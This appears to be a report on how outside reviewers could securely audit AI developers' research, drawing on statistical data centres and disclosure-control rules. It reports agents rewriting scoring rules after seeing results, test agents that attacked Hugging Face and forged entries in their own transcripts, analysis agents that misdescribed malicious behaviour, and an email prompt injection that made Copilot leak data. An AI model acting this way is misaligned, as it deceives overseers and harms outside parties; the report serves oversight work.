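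Hurel and colleagues consider the power to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access. Asking questions and seeing test results carry the least risk overall. A reviewer of finished research can do much of her work with the results, so much of it needs only low-risk access. When she needs to change a model, she can use a copy and delete it afterwards, so her changes never reach customers. The copy would still need guarding, because a thief could use a model whose safety training had been removed.

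These ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. The matrix also has no row for an experiment's code, logs and internal messages, which a reviewer of research would read most. The main risk with that material is probably capability reconstruction, since a log of failed runs could save a rival months of work. A developer would have to make its own ratings for that material.

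A model can leak once it leaves its owner's machines, as one case in the report shows. In February 2023, Meta gave vetted outside researchers access to LLaMA, a model it was developing, but did not restrict access to the underlying files or keep the model in a secure setting. The full model ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

### The computing a reviewer needs

Statistical centres can have powerful computers because they are often part of high-performance computing facilities, according to *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*. How much computing power a reviewer needs depends on the check she is doing. She might, for example, be checking the claim from the previous section, where a developer said that a new training method had halved its model's rate of false answers on a test of 1,000 questions.

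The check that needs the least computing is to rescore the stored answers. There are 1,000 from each version of the model, and an ordinary desktop computer can rescore them all in moments. This would be enough to show that the new model refuses more often.

The stored answers might be incomplete, or might come from a different model than the one on sale. To check, the reviewer has to rerun the questions on both versions. For this she needs working copies of the models and some accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the calculation when a model is trained or used.

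Repeating the training is far more expensive. Suppose one training run used 256 accelerators for four days, or 24,576 accelerator-hours. Training results vary by chance, so the reviewer wants three runs with the old method and three with the new. The six runs would take 147,456 accelerator-hours and cost about $442,000, assuming a price of $3 per accelerator-hour. She could train smaller models instead, but a method that works on a small model may not work on a large one. It makes sense to start with the cheap checks and repeat the training only if they leave a serious doubt.

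The reviewer also needs the developer's internal tools. The training program may depend on the company's own software libraries, storage and job scheduler, and might not start on a computer with only standard packages. But she should write her own scoring program, because if she uses the developer's, she will repeat any error in it. Hers would need little more than the Python that both statistical networks already provide.

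A reviewer may also want to bring in test questions that the developer has never seen. Under the FSRDC procedure, she would have to send them to the custodian's staff to load. If those staff worked for the developer, they could read the questions and tell colleagues what to expect.

### Where the review could take place

A room at the developer's offices would be the closest match to an FSRDC lab. The accelerators and internal tools are already there, and nothing confidential has to leave the building. However, the developer also controls who enters, the computers and the logs. Hurel and colleagues make developers solely responsible for every technical control the paper recommends, and for examining the pattern of evaluators' queries. This makes sense for preventing theft, but in a research review the developer would be able to see from the same logs which runs the reviewer suspected.

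An outside body could hold the detailed logs and alert the developer only when someone tried to remove a file. The same body could keep a dated copy of the research record from the first day, because a developer that knew what the reviewer suspected would have much more reason to edit the record than ONS has to alter an economist's data halfway through her project.

A remote desktop would let reviewers work from anywhere, which matters because there are so few of them. But without a guarded room, it offers less protection against photographs and depends heavily on secure logins. Hurel and colleagues cite a case from August 2025 in which thieves used login tokens stolen from a chatbot supplier to take large amounts of data from companies that used Salesforce, a business software service. Developers can limit this risk with physical security keys and logins that expire automatically.

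The developer could also use different settings for different files, as the SRS does. The reviewer could then open scores and harmless transcripts remotely, and the training code only in the room. The developer should not copy the SRS rule that the strictest file determines access to the whole project. Under that rule, she would have to do even her simplest recount on site if the project included one page of training code.

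A third party, such as a university, could provide a more neutral facility. If it held a copy of the model, it could keep the logs and let the reviewer work without the developer watching. But the third party would need accelerators and strong security, the developer would have to make its internal tools work there, and thieves would have a second target. One compromise would be to follow the FSRDCs, where partner institutions house the labs while the data stay on the Census Bureau's servers. A university could likewise run the room and connect it to the developer's machines. The developer would no longer control who enters the room, but it could still see activity on its servers unless someone else ran the logging.

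Hardware enclaves offer a way to run a test without either side seeing the other's secrets. An enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator should not be able to read. Hurel and colleagues recommend enclaves as a protection against model theft and accidental exposure. A test would go roughly like this:

1. The developer and the reviewer agree on a program that asks the questions, scores the answers and releases only the totals. Both of them inspect it.
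2. The enclave loads the program, and the chip produces a signed code that identifies exactly what has been loaded. Each side checks that the code matches the program they agreed on.
3. The developer sends in the model and the reviewer sends in her questions. Both are encrypted so that only this enclave can open them.
4. The program runs the test, releases the totals and deletes everything else.

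This resembles the arrangement that Bailie and Gong describe, in which an agency runs a researcher's program on records she never sees. Here, though, the party running the machine cannot see the reviewer's questions either.

Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and attackers can sometimes work out secrets from a chip's timing or power use. The enclave also cannot verify that the developer supplied the right model, so someone independent would have to compare the supplied model with the one customers use.

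Enclaves also make it hard to follow up a suspicion. If the agreed program had reported only the rate of false answers, it would have appeared to confirm the developer's claim, and the reviewer would have missed the refusals unless they had planned to count them. Enclaves therefore suit narrow questions, such as whether a score holds up on new test items. To find out why an agent changed a scoring rule, the reviewer has to be able to read the files.

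### When the material can act

Business records on a Census server are passive data, but an AI agent can issue commands. When a reviewer reruns an experiment, the agent may be able to affect any computer or account that its software can reach. The secure setting therefore has to protect the surrounding network from the agent as well as the records from the visitor. Hurel and colleagues recognise misbehaviour by models as a separate kind of risk, but they concentrate on what people do with access, so the matrix has no rating for model misbehaviour.

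The reviewer should read old logs on one machine and rerun agents on another. The second machine should have no connection to the internet, to the systems that serve the developer's customers or to other projects, and should hold no passwords that work elsewhere. Logs from the reruns should go where the agent cannot edit them, and a person should be able to shut the agent down at any time.

The reviewer's AI tool needs limits too, since it may follow instructions it finds in a transcript. In early 2025, researchers found that an outside email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI office assistant, leak private data. The reviewer's tool should therefore have no way to send anything out.

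Isolation can make an experiment harder to repeat. If the original agent searched the web, a new agent without web access will behave differently. The developer could save every page the original agent received and supply those pages for the rerun, but agents rarely take exactly the same steps twice, so the new agent may request a page that nobody saved. The custodian's staff could then fetch the page and add it to the saved set, much as Census staff load outside data for a researcher. The reviewer would note the addition in her report, because the page may have changed since the original experiment.

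## How much detail the outsider sees

A researcher in a secure room can read whatever is in the files, so the custodian also has to decide what the files contain. It removes names and other direct identifiers, and may replace some details with codes that let a researcher see that two records belong to the same person without learning who it is. It then supplies only the variables the project needs, a practice called data minimisation. An economist studying research spending would get each firm's turnover, industry and research budget, but not its directors' pay.

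Bailie and Gong list further questions for the custodian: whether the file covers everyone or only a sample, whether the agency built it by linking several sources, and whether a researcher could recognise somebody by accident. A sample is safer because an intruder who knows a firm well still can't be sure that the firm is in the file.

Ritchie advises settling the level of detail last, which is why Ritchie and Tava call it "the residual". An AI developer often can't reduce the detail much, because a summary of a transcript won't show whether an agent rewrote a scoring rule. The developer then has to rely on its other controls, or find a way for the reviewer to get an answer without handling the transcripts. Two systems already do the latter with official records.

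### Synthetic records at the Census Bureau

The Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP) asks American households about their work, income and benefits. The Census Bureau linked the answers to tax and benefit records, which made the file too revealing to publish, so the bureau released an artificial version called the SIPP Synthetic Beta. Statisticians modelled how all the variables in the real file vary together, then replaced the real values with random draws from the model. They repeated this to produce four files, so that users can measure how much uncertainty the process adds.

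The Census Bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data* describes how researchers get results from the real file:

1. The researcher applies with a short description of her project and a list of variables. The Bureau checks only whether the file can support the work, and generally expects to approve applications within five business days.
2. She downloads the synthetic files and writes her analysis program in SAS or Stata, two statistics packages. The program has to run without errors.
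3. She sends the Bureau her program, her synthetic results and a memo listing the output she wants. The Bureau processes these uploads twice a month.
4. Staff run the program on the confidential file, check the results and email her what they approve. A simple request can take as little as seven business days, but staff return any program that fails.

This arrangement is called a validation server. The Bureau doesn't charge for validation, but it limits how much output each project can have, so researchers do best to wait until they have final results before requesting it. The Bureau strongly urges them not to publish anything it hasn't validated. *A Penny Synthesized Is a Penny Earned?* supports that advice: it compares the synthetic and confidential files and reports a median difference of 8 per cent for descriptive statistics and 24 per cent for regressions, which estimate how one variable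 changes with others. A gap of 24 per cent would turn a real effect of $1,000 into about $760 or $1,240.

Researchers used to work on a Synthetic Data Server at Cornell University. According to the Census Bureau's *Application to use the SIPP Synthetic Beta*, they could not download the data, but they could take away their synthetic results without Bureau staff reviewing them first. Access through Cornell ended in October 2022, and the Bureau announced the current download system in July 2024. The old server had software similar to the Bureau's, so a program that worked there would probably work on the confidential file. Users now have to match the Bureau's software versions themselves.

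### Health records in OpenSAFELY

OpenSAFELY is a platform for research on family doctors' patient records in England. It covers more than 99 per cent of the population and runs inside the data centres of the two companies that supply the doctors' record systems. Researchers built it during the COVID-19 pandemic, and it opened to other subjects in February 2026, at £25,000 per project (Bennett Institute, *OpenSAFELY news*, 2026). The institute, part of Oxford University, checks applications for completeness and feasibility, and NHS England decides which to approve.

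*OpenSAFELY* (Nab, Schaffer and colleagues, 2024) describes how a study on the platform works. The researcher specifies the patients and variables she wants, and the software generates dummy data, meaning random records with the same layout as the real ones. She writes and tests her program on these, then submits it through a website. The platform runs the program on the real records, and she sees only the resulting tables and graphs. Two people independently check anything she wants to release.

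Few people can see more than that. According to the Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY*, only developers at the record companies can open the raw records. A few OpenSAFELY engineers can see a version with codes in place of identifiers, and a few staff can check the extract made for each study.

Because the researcher writes her program without seeing real records, it contains nothing confidential and she can publish it. OpenSAFELY keeps a public log of everything anyone runs on the real data. Researchers may keep their code private while they develop it, but must publish it with their results, and within 12 months of first running it on real records. Nab and colleagues say the log discourages people from trying many hypotheses until one works. They also found that researchers had shared the code for all 59 completed OpenSAFELY papers indexed by January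 2024, compared with under 0.5 per cent in medical research generally.

The dummy data have drawbacks, which Nab and colleagues acknowledge. Unlike SIPP's synthetic records, which roughly preserve the relationships in the real file, OpenSAFELY's dummy records have no connection to real patients, so a researcher can't use them to judge whether a study is feasible. She may also take longer to fix a program when she can't look at the records that broke it. If a clinic had entered weights in pounds instead of kilograms, for example, the dummy data wouldn't show it.

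### A script for 50,000 transcripts

An AI developer could offer reviewers a similar service. Suppose its agents have carried out 50,000 experimental runs, and a reviewer wants to know how often an agent changed its measure of success after seeing results. The developer gives her mock transcripts with invented tasks but the same layout as the real ones. She writes a script that finds the first command in each transcript that opens a results file, then looks for later edits to the scoring program.

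She plants a change in 500 of 1,000 mock transcripts and tests the script on all of them. It finds 450 of the changes and wrongly flags 10 of the other 500 transcripts. The developer then runs the script on the real transcripts and reports that it flagged 1,880.

That doesn't mean there were 1,880 changes. If the script makes errors at the same rates on real transcripts, it catches 90 per cent of the changes and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. Let *x* be the true number of changes:

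0.90*x* + 0.02(50,000 − *x*) = 1,880

This gives *x* = 1,000. The script found 900 of the changes, missed 100 and raised 980 false alarms, so more than half the flags are wrong. The estimate also depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which is uncertain. Ten false alarms in 500 transcripts are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from 1 to 3.5 per cent. The same number of flags would imply about 1,550 changes at 1 per cent and about 150 at 3.5 per cent.

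The reviewer has learned that the problem is probably real and involves at most a few per cent of runs, without seeing any of the developer's training methods. A second script could count how many flagged runs support a particular published claim. But neither script would show why an agent made a change, which may have been to fix a bug or to loosen the measure and get a better score. Her script would also miss an agent that left the scoring program alone and redefined success in its write-up, and mock transcripts can't reveal tricks she hasn't thought of.

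A more serious difficulty is that the developer's staff run the script. They will know what the reviewer suspects as soon as they read her code, and they might alter the script, the output or the transcripts.

Before the reviewer submits her script, the developer could therefore give an outside body a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. That body could later confirm that the script had run on the same file. It could also run the script itself, if the developer let it hold a copy of the file. Following OpenSAFELY, the reviewer could publish every script she used, but wait until her report came out.

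None of this would reveal that runs were missing from the start. If the agents had made 60,000 runs and the developer left out the 10,000 most embarrassing, the file would still have a valid fingerprint and the script would run without errors. To catch the omission, the reviewer needs a second record, such as the log of jobs on the developer's accelerators. She could draw 30 jobs at random from that log and look for each one in the file. With a sixth of the runs missing, the chance that all 30 would be there is (5/6)³⁰, or about 0.4 per cent. But an outside body would have to keep the log from the beginning, because a developer willing to remove runs from the file could also remove them from its own log.

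### What a reviewer loses when detail goes

A statistician often doesn't need exact figures. If an agency adds random noise of about 20 per cent to each firm's turnover, the errors mostly cancel out in an average over many firms. With 10,000 firms of similar size, the remaining error would be about 0.2 per cent.

A reviewer may be looking for a single event. Suppose an agent opened its results at 14:05 and edited the scoring program at 14:20. If the developer rounded all times down to the hour, both events would appear at 14:00, and the reviewer couldn't tell which came first, even with 10,000 more transcripts rounded the same way.

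The developer can still remove some things safely. It can replace employees' names with codes, as long as each person keeps the same code throughout, so that the reviewer can see whether the person who approved a change also wrote the paper. It can also replace a setting in the training recipe with a label describing what was removed. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies redact sensitive information that is not core to the results. A developer might treat too much as non-core, so someone independent should look at the material removed in a random sample of redactions and check that the labels are accurate.

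### Drawing a random sample

The reviewer could also read a small number of transcripts in full. She would choose them at random from a numbered list of all the runs, after the developer has lodged the fingerprint, so that the developer could not pick its best work.

The sample size depends on how rare a fault the outsider wants to find. If a fault occurs in a proportion *p* of runs, the probability that a random sample of *n* runs misses it is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

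| Transcripts read | Fault in 1 run in 20 | Fault in 1 run in 100 | Fault in 1 run in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | Under 0.1% | 5% | 74% |
| 1,000 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 37% |
| 3,000 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 5% |

An outsider needs to read roughly 3/*p* sampled transcripts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault at least once, where *p* is the proportion of transcripts that contain it. Sampling works well for common faults but is a poor way to find a single decisive run. A sample of 3,000 would miss a single bad run among 50,000 about 94 per cent of the time. If a claim depends on a particular run, she should ask for that run by name.

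Sampling also makes the script's count more reliable. The reviewer could read 100 of the 1,880 flagged transcripts. If 48 contained a real change, she could estimate that about 900 of all the flagged transcripts did, with a likely range of roughly 700 to 1,100. She would no longer have to assume that the script performs as well on real transcripts as on mock ones. She could also read 300 unflagged transcripts, but even if she found no changes there, the script could still have missed up to about 480. She would have read 400 transcripts in all, or 0.8 per cent of the file.

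### Levels of access to models and information

Charnock and colleagues wrote for evaluators who test whether a new model has dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for these evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't closely define it. Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to the model, information about it, and time, and combine them into three levels, which differ mainly as follows:

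| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Ask questions and read answers and reasoning, with safety filters on or off | Also retrain it on the evaluator's own data and see the probability of each word | Also inspect and change its internal workings |
| Training data | Topics included and excluded | The same | Detailed breakdown of the contents |
| The developer's own tests | Statements about the results, including conflicting ones | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
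| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

A reviewer of finished research needs a different mix of access. Most of the faults in the earlier examples would show up in transcripts, which evaluators receive only at Level 3, but the reviewer could find many of them without querying the model. At Level 1, the developer need only state what its tests found, which may be the claim the reviewer needs to check. Charnock and colleagues allow companies to give different levels of access to different things, so a developer could offer full transcripts with little or no access to the model.

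The paper describes Level 2 as "clearly within reach" for leading companies. Level 3 is more experimental, and as of January 2026 the paper reported no known case of an outside evaluator trying full access to the internals of a private model. The paper bases its levels on published accounts, which may not reflect what companies provide in private. Those accounts also show companies giving evaluators too little time, as with two evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 who had less than a week.

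### What METR received at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outsiders examine what the agents had done. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third was a METR contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the examination in unusual detail.

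The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the material.

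The outside reviewers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not access either. The reviewers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had added, and OpenAI set the dates the review would cover. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how good OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were.

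At first, the investigators depended on OpenAI's choice of records. For the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. Some of these were already in the first set. METR then drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to a transcript. It concluded that agents in its set had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Because many transcripts were incomplete, it estimated that it had a little over 90 per cent of those agents' activity on the board. A reviewer of ordinary research could use the same test if she had two records to compare.

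The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these in the time available, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. METR saw no sign that OpenAI had edited the transcripts, but relied on OpenAI's word that it had not. The agents themselves had tampered with some transcripts. METR estimated that over 7 per cent contained false entries, in small trials that were easy to spot, and it could not rule out better-hidden changes. A research record can therefore be unreliable even when the developer is honest.

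OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's published report. It also limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, although METR's private report had over 100. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the discussion site LessWrong called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US body that investigates transport accidents. METR has said that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

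With more time, the investigators could have read more of the material themselves, but not all of it. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, or about 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. METR therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages. The agents missed data, invented differences between two sets of transcripts and sometimes described malicious behaviour too kindly. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR did not catch the analysis agents lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

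## How statistical outputs are checked before release

A statistical agency has narrower grounds for withholding a result than OpenAI had with METR's report, and it publishes most of its tests in advance. These tests are part of statistical disclosure control, the rules and methods that keep published statistics from revealing facts about a single person or firm.

Suppose the economist studying research spending wants to publish this table for one industry:

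| Region | Firms | Research spending (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| North | 12 | 40 |
| South | 15 | 55 |
| West | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 31 | 104 |

The table names nobody, but whether she can take it out of a secure centre depends on which centre she used.

### From request to release

The Census Bureau must approve everything that leaves a Federal Statistical Research Data Center (FSRDC), including graphs, programs, research notes and written summaries as well as tables, according to the FSRDCs' *Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024).

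The economist puts her table in one folder and her supporting evidence in another. The evidence includes a memo describing the request, the number of firms behind each figure, measures of how much the largest firms dominate it, and the programs that produced the results. She must show that the table passes every test, even if the practical risk is low.

The centre's administrator reviews the researcher's request to release output and may ask for changes. The request then goes to a disclosure avoidance officer at Census Bureau headquarters, who can approve most requests alone. The officer takes harder cases, such as those involving very small groups or unusual kinds of output, to the Disclosure Review Board, which meets on Mondays. The Bureau emails the approved output to the researcher.

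Written descriptions of results are checked too, because they can reveal information about the numbers. If the economist writes only that an effect is "positive and statistically significant", she can use a faster review. If she calls it "large", she has to supply the full evidence, because the word reveals something about the effect's size. Programs also get a faster review if they contain no data. A line that selects incomes above 100,000 is usually acceptable, but one that selects incomes above 104,326 is not, because she probably took that number from the confidential file.

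In Britain, the economist would send the table to the ONS staff who support the SRS. They check that it fits the project's aims and protects the people and firms in the data, according to ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance* (2024). Until June 2024, ONS had three levels of clearance, with stricter requirements for results that would circulate more widely, but it now has one. After clearance, she can keep the table indefinitely and share it within the terms of her project, which should spare her a second check when a draft becomes a published paper.

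OpenSAFELY, the platform for English patient records, limits file types and the number of rows in a table, and researchers may request only the files their project needs (*Releasing research outputs from the Level 4 server*). It has also restricted HTML reports because they can contain hidden code and a lot of text that is hard to separate from the results (*updated output checking processes*).

### Too few firms behind a figure

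The simplest test is a minimum number of contributors to each figure. A figure based on one firm reveals that firm's data, and a figure based on two lets each firm work out the other's. The Federal Statistical Research Data Centers' *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2021) therefore sets a general minimum of three, with higher minimums for tax data.

| Data | Minimum count |
|---|---|
| Census Bureau data | 3 people, households or firms |
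| US tax data on firms | 3 for a national figure, 10 for a state, 20 for a smaller area, 100 for a ZIP code |
| SRS default | 10 |

The SRS figure of ten comes from the Department for Education's *Statistical Disclosure Control Policy for DfE data* (2026), which covers English education records held in the service. ONS chose ten because it protects many kinds of data and is easy for staff to check. A dataset's owner can choose another number. Where education records are linked to university data, for example, researchers round every count of people to the nearest five and leave out percentages based on fewer than 22.5 people. In 2023, OpenSAFELY raised its threshold for hiding small numbers to seven and began to require rounding as well (*Updated disclosure control guidance*, 2023).

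The four firms in the West would pass the Census Bureau's general minimum and fail the SRS default. The economist could delete their figure, but anyone could get it back by subtracting the North and South from the total: 104 − 40 − 55 = 9. She has three ways around this:

- Combine the West with the South, giving 19 firms and spending of 64 million. The Census Bureau prefers this method.
- Hide a second region. If she also removes the North, readers learn only that the two regions together spent 49 million.
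- Change the total to 95 million, the sum of the figures that remain. The Department for Education requires this for its data, but it works only if nobody has published the original total elsewhere.

Some statistics expose a single record, however large the group is. In a file of firms, the maximum is a particular firm's value, and the median may be too. The Census Bureau normally has researchers replace a median with the average of at least 11 observations around it, and it releases a maximum only if at least 11 observations share that value.

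Regression results are usually safer because each coefficient summarises a relationship across the whole sample. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) classes regression coefficients as safe and totals and averages as unsafe. But a regression with almost as many coefficients as observations can reveal individual values. With 12 firms and 12 coefficients, for example, the equation can reproduce each firm's value exactly. Checkers therefore look at the degrees of freedom (here, the number of observations minus the number of coefficients). For education data in the SRS, this must be above ten.

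### One firm that dominates the total

A total can reveal information about a single firm even when it covers many. Suppose 12 firms have a combined turnover of 100 million. The largest has 70 million, the second 20 million and the other ten share 10 million.

The second firm can subtract its own turnover from the total, so it knows that the largest has at most 80 million. That is 10 million too high, an error of 10/70, or about 14 per cent. The Census Bureau decides whether an estimate like this is too close by using the p% rule. If *T* is the total, *x*₁ the largest contribution and *x*₂ the second largest, the figure passes when:

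*T* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ ≥ (*p*/100) × *x*₁

Here the left side is 10 million. If *p* is 10, the right side is 7 million and the total passes. If *p* is 15, the right side is 10.5 million and the total fails.

The Bureau keeps its actual value of *p* secret, probably because knowing it would help one firm estimate another's turnover. If the second firm knew that the total had passed a 10 per cent rule, it would know that the ten small firms had at least a tenth of the largest firm's turnover. The small firms and the largest have a combined turnover of 80 million, so the largest can have no more than 80/1.1, or about 73 million. The error in the second firm's estimate of the largest firm's turnover would fall from 14 per cent to 4 per cent.

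For data from before 1992, the Bureau uses the (n,k) rule, which limits the share of a total that the largest *n* firms can hold. A total can pass one rule and fail the other. If three firms held 72, 20 and 8 per cent of a total, it would pass a 10 per cent p% rule, since 8 is about 11 per cent of 72, but it would fail an (n,k) rule that limited the largest two firms to 90 per cent.

Checkers also have to consider how many of the people in a sample work for the same firm. The Federal Statistical Research Data Centers give the example of a study of 1,000 workers, of whom 950 make up the entire workforce of one firm. The other 50 each work for a different firm of about that size. A table of the workers' earnings would mostly describe one firm's payroll, even though the sample is large and no firm is much bigger than the others. For studies like this, researchers have to report how many of the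 sampled workers each firm employs.

### Subtracting one result from another

Two tables that each pass every test can still disclose confidential data when combined. Suppose the economist publishes total research spending of 61 million for 14 firms, and later publishes a total of 52 million for 13 of them. Both counts are above ten, but a reader can subtract one total from the other, which is called differencing, and learn that the fourteenth firm spent 9 million. Rounding to four significant digits, which the Census Bureau requires for most statistics, wouldn't help because neither total has more than four.

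The FSRDCs use the term "implicit sample" for the group left when one published sample is subtracted from another. In their basic example, a researcher publishes results for 127 people and for 75 of the same people, which creates an implicit sample of 52. She has to list that group in her request and show that it passes the usual tests. She also has to look for implicit samples created by her earlier releases, by other projects and by official publications.

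This can make a mistake hard to correct. Suppose the economist publishes average research spending for 500 firms, then discovers that two of them belong to another industry. The corrected average covers 498 firms, and releasing it would create an implicit sample of two, which is below the minimum. She may therefore be unable to correct the published figure. The FSRDCs advise researchers not to publish results from samples that might change, and strongly discourage them from releasing intermediate results.

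Differencing doesn't require one group to sit inside another. Take four firms, A, B, C and D, and publish every total that covers three of them:

| Firms | Total |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 |
| A, B, D | 70 |
| A, C, D | 80 |
| B, C, D | 90 |

Each firm appears in three of the four totals, so the totals add up to three times the sum for the whole group. They add up to 300, so the group's sum is 100. The total that leaves out Firm A is 90, so Firm A's value must be 10, and the other three values can be worked out in the same way. The totals still pass the implicit-sample test, because each covers three firms and no group contains another.

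With enough published figures, an intruder with a computer can do this to a much larger file, so the Census Bureau also limits the volume of output. An officer can't approve a release alone if it brings the total above 5,000 estimates, or if the sample has fewer than 30 people or firms per estimate. With a sample of 3,000 firms, for example, the board has to review any release that brings the total above 100 estimates. The count carries over from one request to the next, so researchers can't avoid the limits by splitting up a large request. A corrected estimate counts again.

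The Federal Statistical Research Data Centers accept that researchers can't know everything that others have released from the same data. They also say the older methods no longer suffice against an intruder with enough computing power and outside information. The Census Bureau is moving towards methods such as differential privacy, which adds random noise and puts a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn. Results for places with fewer people than the least populous state often already need added noise.

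### Fixed rules and trained judgement

A threshold is a hard limit under rules-based checking, but a starting point under principles-based checking, where a trained checker can allow an exception.

Preen and colleagues use zeros to explain why fixed rules go wrong. A table showing that nobody in a region earns more than a certain amount reveals something about every resident. But a zero is harmless when no other result was possible, as in a table showing that nobody born without an organ developed cancer in it. A fixed rule on zeros applies to both tables, so it either blocks the harmless one or releases the harmful one.

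Agencies differ in how they treat zeros. The Census Bureau treats a count of zero as safe. The Department for Education generally permits zeros, but it treats a cell containing none or all of a group as high risk and usually has researchers hide it, unless both people checking the output agree that the cell reveals nothing new.

Preen and colleagues write that a researcher who wants an exception under the principles-based approach must show that the output reveals nothing confidential, that it is important, and that the request is exceptional. The checker makes the final decision. For education data in the SRS, however, ONS staff usually can't grant the exception themselves. The researcher has to persuade the Department for Education that the small number in her output identifies nobody, even when combined with other published statistics, and that her research depends on it.

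The FSRDCs come closer to applying fixed rules, but they also allow some judgement. An officer who can't approve a table may take it to the Disclosure Review Board, where the researcher can argue for releasing it unchanged.

Preen and colleagues prefer the principles-based approach, and the examples above support them. A minimum of ten firms would block the total for the four western firms even if all four had already published their spending, but allow the two totals for 14 and 13 firms. However, judgement requires training for both researchers and checkers, and it is harder to audit. If a checker refuses an exception, the researcher may not be able to tell whether the checker was being cautious or disliked her result, which is less of a problem with a numerical threshold.

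### Software that does the first check

SACRO, short for Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs, is a free set of tools that applies the routine tests while a researcher works. Its core is a Python package called ACRO, which can also be used from R and Stata. The process goes like this:

1. The researcher writes her usual command for a table or regression and puts "acro" in front of it.
2. The software produces the result and tests it against limits that the custodian has set. By default, it uses a minimum count of ten, a p% rule of 10 per cent and a limit of 90 per cent on the share held by the two largest contributors.
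3. It tells her which figures failed and why. She can hide them, change the table or ask for an exception.
4. When she finishes, it saves her chosen outputs with a report on every test. A human checker opens these in a separate viewer and decides what to release.

In one demonstration, Preen and colleagues made a 24-cell table of average grant income. The software blanked out the seven cells that failed at least one test. The researchers also show how to attach a reason to an exception request. The software accepts their sample reason, "Trust me, I'm a professor!", and passes it on to the human checker.

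A "pass" means only that an output has met the minimum tests. ACRO doesn't check for differencing, because it tests each result as the researcher produces it, without comparing it with earlier ones. It would approve the totals for 14 and 13 firms separately. It also has limited support for graphs, and it sends anything it doesn't recognise, presumably including a trained AI model, to a person.

Five British research environments took part in the project: OpenSAFELY and four centres in Scotland. They commented on the design and tested whether they could install the software and let it run. They disagreed about how risky it was to allow Python on their systems. Since then, organisations including Public Health Scotland and SAIL, the Welsh data service, have begun to deploy SACRO, which is evidence that the tools are usable. Preen and colleagues also expect the tools to cut costs and human error,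 but an installation test can't establish either. That would require giving checkers the same outputs with and without the software, then comparing the time they took and the leaks they missed.

### Waiting for a checker

One argument for using software is the shortage of staff. Preen and colleagues cite a warning from DARE UK, the programme that funded SACRO, that a lack of people to check outputs is holding back the growth of secure research centres. The SRS alone has hundreds of live projects, and each may send several requests.

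| Output | Time to allow |
|---|---|
| Typical FSRDC results | At least 6 weeks |
| FSRDC programs | At least 1 week, or several weeks for a large amount of code |
| FSRDC sign and significance only | About 1 week |
| SRS outputs | 5 or 10 working days, in different ONS bulletins |

The six-week figure comes from the Census Bureau's 2026 handbook. The 2024 procedures handbook gave eight weeks. Neither figure is a measured average, and cases that go to the board can take longer. The Bureau won't hurry a decision to meet a conference deadline.

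In one bulletin to users, ONS gave five working days as the time for handling an SRS request, but restarted the count whenever a researcher answered a query. If staff sent a question on the fifth day and the researcher replied on the sixth, the request could take until the eleventh. In another bulletin, sent while ONS was planning to move the SRS to a new platform, it asked users to allow at least ten working days and reported that recent requests had taken nearer 15 on average. These figures may be out of date, since ONS has dropped the planned move.

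### Confidential, not correct

None of the numerical tests depends on whether the finding is right, so a table with a serious coding error can pass. If the economist's regression showed that research spending lowered productivity instead of raising it, the checker would reach the same decision because the sample would contain the same firms.

The Census Bureau requires every paper based on its confidential data to carry a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and that the Bureau reviewed the work for access, use and disclosure protection. The Federal Statistical Research Data Centers explain that such papers aren't official products because the Bureau hasn't reviewed their quality. For linked education and criminal justice records, the Department for Education requires researchers to show any publication to the two departments involved ten working days in advance, but they are free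 to publish their findings "without interference" as long as they respect the agreement and the law.

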